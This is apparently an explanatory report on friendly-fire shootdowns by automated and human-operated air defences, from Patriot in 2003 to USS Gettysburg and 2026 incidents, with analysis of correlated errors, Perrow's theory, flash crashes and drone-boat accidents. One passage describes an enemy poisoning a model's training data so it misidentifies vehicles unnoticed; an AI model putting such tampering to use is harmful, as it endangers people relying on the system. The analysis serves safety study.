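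*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter, gives the most detailed account. He had been embedded with the battery that fired, but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources. They told him that the screen showed a highly credible ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. With seconds left, an officer at the command centre ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, which set off an automated launch of two missiles.

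The operators could have opened another display that showed whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs, the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check that display.

These versions may describe the same event from different positions. An officer who readies the launchers of a battery in automatic mode has in effect approved the shot, even if the computer chooses the moment. But the officer may not realise that this is the final decision, whereas an operator who is asked to accept a recommendation has a chance to refuse it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the military investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but does not say which ones. This detail matters because following one of those procedures might have saved White.

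A full reconstruction is probably impossible because, according to Riggs, the battalion's electronic data recorders were not working. His report also warrants some caution. It says in one place that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile, while the official inquiry found that the display showed an anti-radiation missile.

His observations from before the invasion are more reliable because he was there. In Kuwait he watched soldiers follow what looked like an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. He also saw crews struggle with missile tracks that matched no real object. Raytheon's trainer couldn't reproduce these tracks, so the crews couldn't practise recognising them.

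According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody told Patriot units in Kuwait. Riggs put the number of false tracks during the war in the hundreds. Assuming there were 200, a low-end figure, only about 4 percent of the missile tracks on Patriot screens would have been real. Crews evidently dismissed nearly all the false ones. The F/A-18 seemed more dangerous to them because, according to his sources, its symbol looked unlike any false track they had seen before.

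### What did automation contribute?

Brookings blames automation most for the Tornado shootdown. It judges that the automated features and the speed of the response were probably enough to cause the shootdown by themselves, though other systems could have prevented it if they had worked. But if one working transponder would have prevented the launch, the automation was not strictly enough by itself. Patriot crews also used much the same automation during about 41,000 friendly sorties and shot down two aircraft.

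The software misidentified the aircraft, and that error gave the crew a reason to hurry. The firing rules permitted a launch, the training encouraged one, and the crew had no other picture of the sky to compare with their screen. A person formally made the decision to fire, but under those conditions this offered very little protection.

The opposing view is that several safeguards had to fail together. The Defense Science Board described a "complex chain of events and failures" and often found too little data to establish exact causes. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis about the Tornado shootdown, objects even to the idea of a chain. It uses a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that serious accidents can happen when parts that each work as designed interact badly.

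Much of the Tornado evidence supports this. The transponder was the only equipment that investigators believed had broken. The software applied its criteria as written, the battery followed its firing rules, and the Tornado kept to the published speeds and heights for its return. But a normal descent into Ali Al Salem matched Patriot's criteria for a missile. Someone would have had to compare the return procedures with those criteria and the positions of the batteries to discover this, because making any one part more reliable would not have revealed it.

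Bad luck does not fully explain the accident, because some of the failures were connected. The communications equipment arrived too late, which deprived the crew of one safeguard, the wider air picture. The inquiry thought the delay might also have deprived them of a second, the Mode 1 codes. The encrypted IFF was also known to be unreliable before the war, so planners had reason to expect that some friendly aircraft would not respond.

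The soldiers who shot down White's F/A-18 had a link to headquarters, and it brought them more reports of a missile. This complicates the inquiry's conclusion that a better link would likely have helped the battery that shot down the Tornado. The conclusion is plausible, since headquarters might have known about returning aircraft. But a second opinion is useful when it rests on different information, such as a flight plan or a check of the object's speed, which a second Patriot radar misreading the same aircraft doesn't provide.

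### More control for the operator

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" were a poor match for the war. The protocol was "largely automatic", and operators learned to trust it. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel's main remedy was more operator involvement and control, but it also wanted new displays and training, a repaired IFF system and safe return corridors for aircraft. SpaceNews summed up the finding as too much autonomy, which covers only part of what the panel wanted fixed.

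The Army later changed its doctrine partly in this direction, limiting automatic fire to ballistic and anti-radiation missiles "to reduce the risk of fratricide", according to the manual quoted by Brookings. Brookings was describing the rules about seventeen years after the shootdowns, so those for crews in 2026 may differ.

This rule would not by itself have saved either aircraft, because both appeared on the screen as missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also launched the missile themselves, so putting their battery in manual mode would have changed little. The new rule is more useful in a war where Patriot has to fight aircraft. Tighter missile criteria, working IFF and a quick check of the object's speed would have been more relevant to the errors of 2003.

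Automatic mode is useful against missiles because a person may take too long to approve each shot in a mass attack. According to Brookings, Raytheon has described the arrangement as automated operation with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". In this report's terms, a person who can only override an automatic launch is on the loop. That person needs time to intervene and a reason to doubt the symbol. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns, thought people were very poor at this kind of monitoring.

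Some evidence suggests that Patriot crews could do better when they had time or had become suspicious. According to Riggs, another battery about 100 miles south of the F/A-18 shootdown saw the symbol for White's companion aircraft change to that of a ballistic missile. Officers there had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Shukla argues that a deliberate pause could also have saved the Tornado, by giving the software time to correct itself or the crew time to compare the track with other information.

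The day after White's death, the crew of the battery that had shot him down saw symbols for fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once, according to Riggs. They had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they held their fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft. The crew's distrust would have been dangerous if even one of the fifteen had been a real missile with a chemical warhead.

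## Do shootdowns still happen when a person decides to fire?

The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on a machine's false identification, and accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on how much of the decision was theirs. Making sure that a person decides whether to fire does not always prevent such shootdowns. In December 2024, the captain of the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* decided to fire, and his ship shot down one American jet and nearly hit another. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American jets in March 2026, and an American pilot may have shot down one more that December.

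The *Gettysburg* case is by far the best documented of the three. The US Navy published a 152-page investigation in December 2025, though it blacked out many passages, including the names of those responsible.

### The night of 21 December

The *Gettysburg* ran the air defence of the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*, but its crew had little practice working with the group. Investigators found that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, as the defence news site TWZ reports in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day exercise at sea to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official complained to investigators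 that nobody ever got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

The cruiser *Gettysburg* reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later, American aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, and several people in its combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat, did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

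Air Force Times gives the most detailed timeline, in Greenwich time. The strikes began around 5 p.m. on 21 December, and the Link 16 data link was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched some strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns.

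The threat was real. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Fabey noted in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the crews had been defending the group for several hours by the time commanders called the jets home.

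The F/A-18s returned as a new shift was taking over in the *Gettysburg*'s combat information center. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was landing, and they restored it only shortly before the shots. An early-warning plane was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser's IFF was also malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on its screens as unknown objects, which the crew took for cruise missiles.

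The reduced radar coverage may have made this mistake easier to make. A ship's crew can check the history of an aircraft they have followed for an hour, while one that suddenly appears nearby looks more like a sea-skimming missile that has just come over the horizon. The investigators' published findings list the coverage gap among that night's problems, but it is unclear how much the gap affected what the crew believed.

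At 11:25 p.m. the *Gettysburg* launched its first missile. The target was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members watched the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit.

A second F/A-18 was approaching the carrier about a minute behind the first. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot lit the afterburners and had his hand on the ejection handle when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. All four aviators survived. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

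### Two false beliefs

Investigators put the mistake down partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, according to Air Force Times.

IFF and Link 16, the ship's two main automatic ways of recognising friendly aircraft, had both been failing for weeks. Sailors told investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed outdated replies, left out Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with the ships' shared radar picture. The Link 16 faults affected the messages in which friendly aircraft report their own positions. Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the shots, which may have made it easier to assume that everything was working.

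The people on duty did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this to the change of shift, while TWZ reports more broadly that crew members had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

A rough calculation shows how strongly these two beliefs could reinforce each other. For an unknown object that does not answer an IFF query,

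odds that it is a missile = (missiles expected ÷ jets expected) × (chance that a missile is silent ÷ chance that a jet is silent)

This example assumes that one friendly jet in 50 fails to answer when the ship's IFF works, so silence multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 50. If the IFF is broken, silence is not evidence either way. The example also assumes that ten jets are still in the air for each incoming missile. A crew that thinks the jets have landed might instead expect ten missiles for each overlooked jet. The table gives the crew's resulting estimate of the chance that the object is a missile.

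| | Crew thinks IFF works | Crew knows IFF is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Crew thinks the jets have landed | 99.8% | 91% |
| Crew knows the jets are returning | 83% | 9% |

With these assumed numbers, a crew that had both facts wrong would be almost certain it faced a missile, when the correct facts would have made a missile seem unlikely. Correcting only one of the mistakes would have left the estimated chance of a missile above 80 percent, and a captain with a carrier to protect might well fire at those odds.

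The calculation leaves out the object's speed and height, radio calls from the pilots, and whatever else the crew could have checked. This information would have mattered, since the investigators found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have recognized the aircraft as friendly, according to The Washington Times. The crew had good reason to expect a missile, because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023 and had done so again that evening. But that expectation made a harmless object look dangerous to people who had lost track of their own aircraft.

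### Who could have stopped the shots?

Speed was only part of the problem. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They failed to give forceful backup, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The investigators also thought physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the cruiser's crew to understand what was happening.

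The group's lawyer was the first person on the admiral's staff to see that something was seriously wrong, after noticing friendly markings on a track that the crew had identified as an enemy cruise missile. Then a call came over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

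TWZ reports that calls to cease fire did go out, but people on the cruiser ignored or didn't hear them. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from aircrews or other stations. People on the *Gettysburg* were also confused about what the ship was shooting at, and the two ships gave the pilots conflicting information.

Five minutes is a very long silence in air defence, but a faster order might still have come too late for the second jet. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, which left about a minute, and probably less, to recognise the mistake and reach the right person. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He could realistically have done so only if his staff had already been watching for signs of friendly fire. The long silence was more dangerous for the third jet, and it is unclear why the *Gettysburg* did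 not fire at it.

The first launch would have been far easier to prevent. The *Truman* was taking its aircraft back on board at the time, so people on the carrier knew that friendly jets were approaching. The cruiser's crew could have corrected one of the two false beliefs by asking who was still in the air, and a proper handover between shifts could have corrected the other.

### The captain and the software

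The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also criticized people up and down the chain of command (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). Crew members had missed warning signs or kept their doubts to themselves, and had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

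Investigators judged the captain by a strict standard, measuring his decision against the "totality of information available" to him, which was more than he had in mind. They accepted that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him correct it. But they also held that he could have understood and addressed the equipment faults and the crew's weak training beforehand. On this view, his main failure was not doing so before the night of the shootdown, when he had plenty of time and no missile on the screen.

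A Navy official told reporters that key people on the *Gettysburg* failed to carry out steps that would have prevented the shots. In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, British and American investigators agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. A human decision can therefore fail even when the crew follows its procedures, and "the operator should have followed the procedure" is a complete answer only when the crew did not.

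The fuller accounts of the investigation leave little doubt that faulty equipment played a part, though the Navy's short public summary is easy to misread on this point. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, but doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it describes the IFF malfunction a few paragraphs later.

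A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. The captain of any of them might have faced a display with similar faults, and replacing Hodges would not have protected pilots returning to those ships.

Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum seems to cover several software faults, and the officer's description suggests the work was continuing. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Both remedies make sense, because better training might have led the crew to question the display, and better software would have shown the jets as friendly.

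Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, took some of the blame. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up from the strike group's equipment and limited proficiency. His admission matters because a cruiser captain cannot arrange a longer exercise or fix the whole fleet's software.

It is unclear what happened to the people involved. Hodges left his command in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, but according to The Washington Times he had completed a standard two-year tour, so his departure may not have been a punishment. Navy officials said they had taken action against those responsible but refused to give details.

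### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

Surface-to-air missiles were suspected at first, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026). That would have made the incident look much like the Patriot shootdowns, and perhaps like another failure of automated air defence. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three jets.

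According to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, the Journal relied on three unnamed people who knew the early findings, and Reuters could not independently confirm the story. Central Command's statement is consistent with either version, because a country's air defences include its fighters. While the investigation was under way, the command's spokesman would not say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

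The reported circumstances resemble those on the *Gettysburg*. Shortly before the shootdown, an Iranian drone had got through Kuwait's defences and killed six American soldiers at a port. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar, according to the Journal's sources as relayed by Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). If so, the pilot may have relied on an identification that someone on the ground had already made, and his decision to fire would have been less independent than it seems.

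Central Command gave the time as 11:03 p.m. Eastern, or 7:03 a.m. in Kuwait. The pilot had daylight, but that would have helped only if he came close enough to recognise the aircraft, and many air-to-air missiles can hit targets from much farther away. A former US Air Force pilot found the incident "perplexing" because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such incidents.

The reports do not give the time between the three missile launches, so the pilot may have made three separate decisions or only one. If he had time to look again after the first shot, he missed two opportunities to recognise his mistake. If he fired all three within seconds, he in practice made only one decision, and the next two jets had no more protection than the first.

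Angry local people confronted an American pilot on the ground after he ejected, apparently taking him for an Iranian. They had just seen a plane come down during an Iranian attack, and no radar display had misled them.

By late September 2026 the cause was still not fully clear. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), an article on a Brazilian aviation site, cites US Congressional Research Service figures that count the three jets as friendly-fire losses, out of four F-15Es lost in the campaign. It also reports that specialists who studied images of the incident thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the three. This supports the Journal's account for that jet, and less directly for the others.

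The friendly fire is therefore well established, but the identification of the shooter rests on unnamed sources and image analysis. It remains unconfirmed who first called the jets hostile, whether the pilot had orders to fire, and whether anyone queried the F-15Es by IFF and got an answer. Until investigators publish findings on these points, the case is good evidence that a human decision may not have been enough to prevent friendly fire, but it offers little evidence of why.

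### An F-16 near Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected, and rescuers recovered him in good condition. Early reports, such as i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026), pointed to an Iranian missile. A day after the crash, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that another American fighter had apparently shot down the F-16, citing officials familiar with the preliminary investigation. The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE* (2026), which relayed that report, noted that Central Command had not confirmed it.

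An Iranian news agency claimed that Iran's air defences had destroyed the jet, then withdrew the claim. Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16. Their statement is weak evidence because Iran has an obvious interest in embarrassing its enemy, although by making it they also gave up credit for a shootdown.

If investigators confirm the American account, it will be harder to blame poor coordination between allies, a possible explanation in Kuwait, because the shooter and the victim would both have belonged to American forces and probably carried compatible identification equipment. For now, the case is only a possible repeat of the problem.

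### What does a person add?

Like the Patriot crews in 2003, the crew of the *Gettysburg* lacked a reliable IFF reply and a full picture of the sky. They were also under threat from real missiles and expected another. The Patriot crews' expectation came partly from the system's software and their training, while the cruiser crew's came from the evening's events and from what they wrongly believed about their own jets. Giving the decision to a person does not remove these causes, because the person depends on the same sensors and has just lived through the same attack.

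Unlike software with fixed rules, however, people can change their minds in response to information that nobody planned for. A sailor who hears that a tanker aircraft is coming in to land can stop treating an unknown track as a missile. The captain of the *Gettysburg* could have asked the carrier for that kind of information.

The evidence also doesn't show that a fully automatic system would have done better. Software working from the same faulty IFF data would probably have classed the F/A-18s as unknown too, and whether it then fired would have depended on its settings. Programming the ship to block every launch while its IFF was broken would have saved the jet, but it could have left the carrier open to one of the real cruise missiles that same night.

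These cases also don't show whether people make such mistakes more often than machines. A shootdown usually leads to an investigation, but a crew that checks again and holds fire on a friendly jet may leave no public record. Without a count of those decisions, nobody can calculate how often human checks succeed. The cases do show that a person's approval isn't enough by itself to protect friendly aircraft.

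## How does one error spread through connected systems?

Each shootdown described so far began with a wrong identification and brought down one to three aircraft. The damage could be greater where armed forces connect their radars, launchers and command posts, because a wrong identification can then reach units that never observed the object. Units that run the same software can also make the same mistake independently. Cutting the data link would stop a false report from spreading, but batteries that share a flawed classifier could still make the same error.

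### One radar, three reports

Suppose the radar at battery A picks up interference, and its software builds a track that looks like a ballistic missile and labels it hostile. Battery A sends the track over a data link to headquarters and to batteries B and C. B's own radar detects nothing there, but B's screen now shows the track from A. C's radar has a faint echo nearby, perhaps from a friendly jet, and C's software attaches that echo to A's track. B and C then both report a hostile missile by radio. The officer at headquarters has now heard from three batteries, all relying on the hostile label that came from A's radar.

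A well-designed network guards against this by recording which radar produced each track, or by letting only one unit report each object. That protection fails if someone passes the track on by voice, or if a headquarters sends it out again under a new number.

The odds calculation used for the *Gettysburg* also shows how strongly the officer should believe that the object is a missile. Each report multiplies the odds of a missile by the chance of that report if the object is a missile, divided by the chance of that report if the object is a friendly aircraft.

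In a hypothetical case, a friendly aircraft is 100 times as likely as a missile before any report. A battery reports "missile" for 95 percent of missiles and 5 percent of friendly aircraft, so one independent "missile" report multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 19.

| What the officer hears | Chance that the object is a missile |
|---|---|
| One report | 16% |
| Three reports that all repeat one radar's track | 16% |
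| Two independent reports | 78% |
| Three independent reports | 99% |

B and C would have sent their repeated reports whether or not A was right, so those reports don't change the odds that A was right.

Two radars of the same type are only partly independent, even when each observes the object itself. If a friendly jet's descent meets one battery's criteria for a missile, it will probably meet the next battery's criteria too. Suppose the second battery also misidentifies 80 percent of the jets that the first mistakes for missiles. Its report then raises the chance that the object is a missile from 16 to only 18 percent. The second report does make some faults less likely, such as a broken receiver at the first battery.

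Shared reports may have reinforced an error before the F/A-18 shootdown of April 2003, when two Patriot batteries and a command centre grew more confident as they exchanged reports of the same apparent missile. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) writes that the missile track was false and probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because the units had arranged their radars in an unusual way. If so, the Patriot missile was fired at a target that did not exist, and its seeker may then have found the jet nearby. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries instead mistook the jet for a missile. Either explanation would account for the matching reports, since two radars can suffer the same interference or misread the same jet by the same rule.

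### Ten batteries

Suppose ten batteries observe one friendly aircraft, and each has a 1 percent chance of classifying it as hostile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The chance that all ten err is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. But if all ten use the same model and the same data, so that either none of them errs or all of them do, the chance that all ten err is 1 percent.

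| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of batteries in error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one errs | 9.6% | 1% |
| Two or more err | 0.4% | 1% |
| Six or more err | about 2 in 10 billion | 1% |
| All ten err | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

On average, ten batteries that share a model make as many errors as ten whose errors are independent, but the shared model's errors occur together, on fewer occasions. When errors are independent and one battery misidentifies an aircraft, the other nine will usually identify it correctly, so a commander who fires only on a majority vote would almost never attack it. When the batteries share a model, voting makes no difference because they all make the same error.

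Real systems fall in between. If half of each battery's error rate came from the shared software and half from its own equipment, all ten would still err together about 0.5 percent of the time. Better maintenance at each battery would barely change that figure.

Scharre regards people as a protection against such mass errors. Different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. This protection is weaker when crews have all learned to fire early and trust the same display, as Patriot crews had in 2003.

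Weapons systems also shared software before AI. The criteria that made the Tornado look like a missile were not unique to the battery that shot it down, and two batteries misidentified the F/A-18. An article in Small Wars Journal instead describes the Tornado shootdown as the failure of a single battery and contrasts it with a future error that would appear at every node running the same AI model.

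A gap in a machine learning model's training data can affect every copy of the model at once. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, reports that Maven's image recognition initially relied on training data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, American analysts tried to use Maven to follow refugees, but it was of little use until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. An enemy could create a similar gap by tampering with the training data so that a model consistently mistakes one kind of vehicle for another. The operators might not notice, because the software would run normally.

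One advantage of sharing a model is that once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every system with one update, whereas ten different systems would need ten investigations.

### How many launches before someone stops it?

The damage also depends on how long a faulty system keeps firing:

launches before the stop = firing rate × reaction delay

If a battery launches one missile every five seconds and people need 60 seconds to stop it, it could fire up to 12 missiles. Ten batteries with the same fault and the same delay could fire up to 120. Halving either the delay or the firing rate halves the maximum. The actual number may be lower, because a battery may run out of missiles or of objects it identifies as targets.

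The reaction delay includes the time people need to notice that the targets are friendly, work out which unit is firing, and reach someone who can stop it. In the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the admiral's staff let nearly five minutes pass without a cease-fire order. A system that fired automatically every five seconds could have launched almost 60 missiles in that time, if it had carried that many and kept finding targets.

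Small Wars Journal recommends deciding in advance who may switch off a suspect model and how the unit will keep working manually. This would reduce delay only after someone had recognised the error.

Scharre also considers a weapon's range, its warhead size and the number of missiles it carries, and compares four weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. If that sensor mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the results differ greatly from weapon to weapon.

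The HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. Each missile can hit only one wrong target, and the operator can then stop launching others. Israel's Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It too can destroy only one radar, but it has far more time to find a wrong one, and its operators may be unable to recall it.

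Scharre's other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One requires a person to approve each target, so an operator who notices the first mistake can prevent the second. The other attacks without approval and could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The sensor's error rate is the same in all four cases, so testing the sensor alone would not reveal most of the difference in risk.

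### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means a fault passes from one part to the next before anyone can step in.

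His best-known example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant, in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

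The F/A-18 shootdown involved a similar surprise. After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a launch would require a deliberate human step. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the order to ready its launchers triggered a launch. ARI quotes John Hawley, who wrote that the officer who gave the order either did not know or did not remember that this would happen. The standby rule and the automatic mode, which let Patriot respond to a sudden missile attack, were both safety measures, but together they led to an unintended launch.

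Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. They called these high-reliability organisations, because they ran complex, dangerous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this largely to constant practice and overlapping checks. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

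The crew of the *Gettysburg* hadn't practised enough with their group and weren't in the habit of speaking up. A high-reliability researcher could reasonably say that the organisation had failed to do what keeps such systems safe. Perrow's supporters could answer that wars and shortages will always leave some crews without enough practice. The accident record can hardly settle this dispute. Perrow never claimed that accidents would be frequent, so a long safe period doesn't refute him, and after an accident someone can nearly always point to a precaution that people neglected.

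Some accidents that look like the ones Perrow described have a simpler explanation. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses one from 1991, when an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery failed to intercept the missile because of a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it little priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. Patriot was already complex and tightly coupled, but people understood the cause and had a remedy, so better management could have prevented the deaths. Any battery with that software could have failed the same way if its crew had left it running long enough.

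Scharre applies Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He expects failures to be rare, but fears that a single one could cause many weapons to attack friendly forces at once. In war, an enemy also looks for such faults and tries to trigger them. Scharre therefore wants a person in the loop partly to stop one failure from causing another, even if that person can't prevent the first.

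He cites the Patriot record as support. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, but crews regained control each time and the losses stopped there. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible for the error that killed the Tornado's crew, because the same conditions could easily have recurred among 41,000 friendly flights. But it is still a guess, and human control didn't prevent a second shootdown ten days after the first.

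### What stopped the financial crashes?

Stock markets offer better-documented examples of automated systems that do damage faster than people can react. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent in a few minutes. According to Scharre's summary, a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, traced this "Flash Crash" to one automated program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and made prices fall further.

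Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes more cautiously that automated trading at least made the crash worse. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange helped end the crash by pausing trade in one important contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

The failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was simpler because it began inside one company. The firm had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to the market. The SEC found that Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July. Some orders then triggered the old function, which could not recognise when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that 212 customer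 orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight itself stopped the orders. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* reports that the SEC identified several failings, including a lack of sufficient written procedures to guide employees in such an emergency. The case fits the formula for launches before the stop very well, since the firing rate was enormous and the delay was long. It is less useful for understanding connected systems, because the fault didn't depend on how other firms' programs behaved. The Flash Crash is a closer comparison for two sides whose machines react to each other.

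Neither case is fully comparable to a battlefield. A trading program can make millions of trades, while a missile battery launching every five seconds would need 540 missiles to fire for 45 minutes, far more than it carries. But no one can undo a missile hit the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

A trading halt works because an exchange can impose it on every buyer and seller at once, so nobody loses by stopping. Scharre points out that war has no arbiter who can do this. A commander can order his own batteries to cease fire, but the enemy can keep launching missiles, and an enemy who learns what triggers the pause may cause one deliberately before attacking. Armed forces can still put automatic limits on firing, but they have to weigh these against the risk of letting missiles through. Regulators didn't have that problem when they introduced more automatic halts after 2010. Exchanges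 triggered over 1,000 halts on one day in August 2015, and an air defence that paused that often would be of little use.

### The drone boats

In the summer of 2025, two US Navy tests of self-driving boats off California went wrong. The accidents show how software can interact badly with its surroundings, although the boats were unarmed and the accidents involved no mistaken targets.

On 23 June support vessels were towing the drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post reproducing a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives the fullest account. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that removed a safety lock, and one drone's autonomous mode came on. In that mode the drone had to keep 80 metres away from other objects, but a rope still tied it to the towboat.

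The drone sped up, slowed down, and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the drone, which then turned and came back towards him. The captain of another towboat put his vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out. The accident took about three minutes.

The accident happened because the unmanned boat was following a rule to keep its distance from other boats while it was being towed out of harbour as a precaution. Each measure was sensible on its own. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode more clearly.

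The second accident came weeks later. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. L3Harris told Manson that the operator who caused the June accident did not work for the company.

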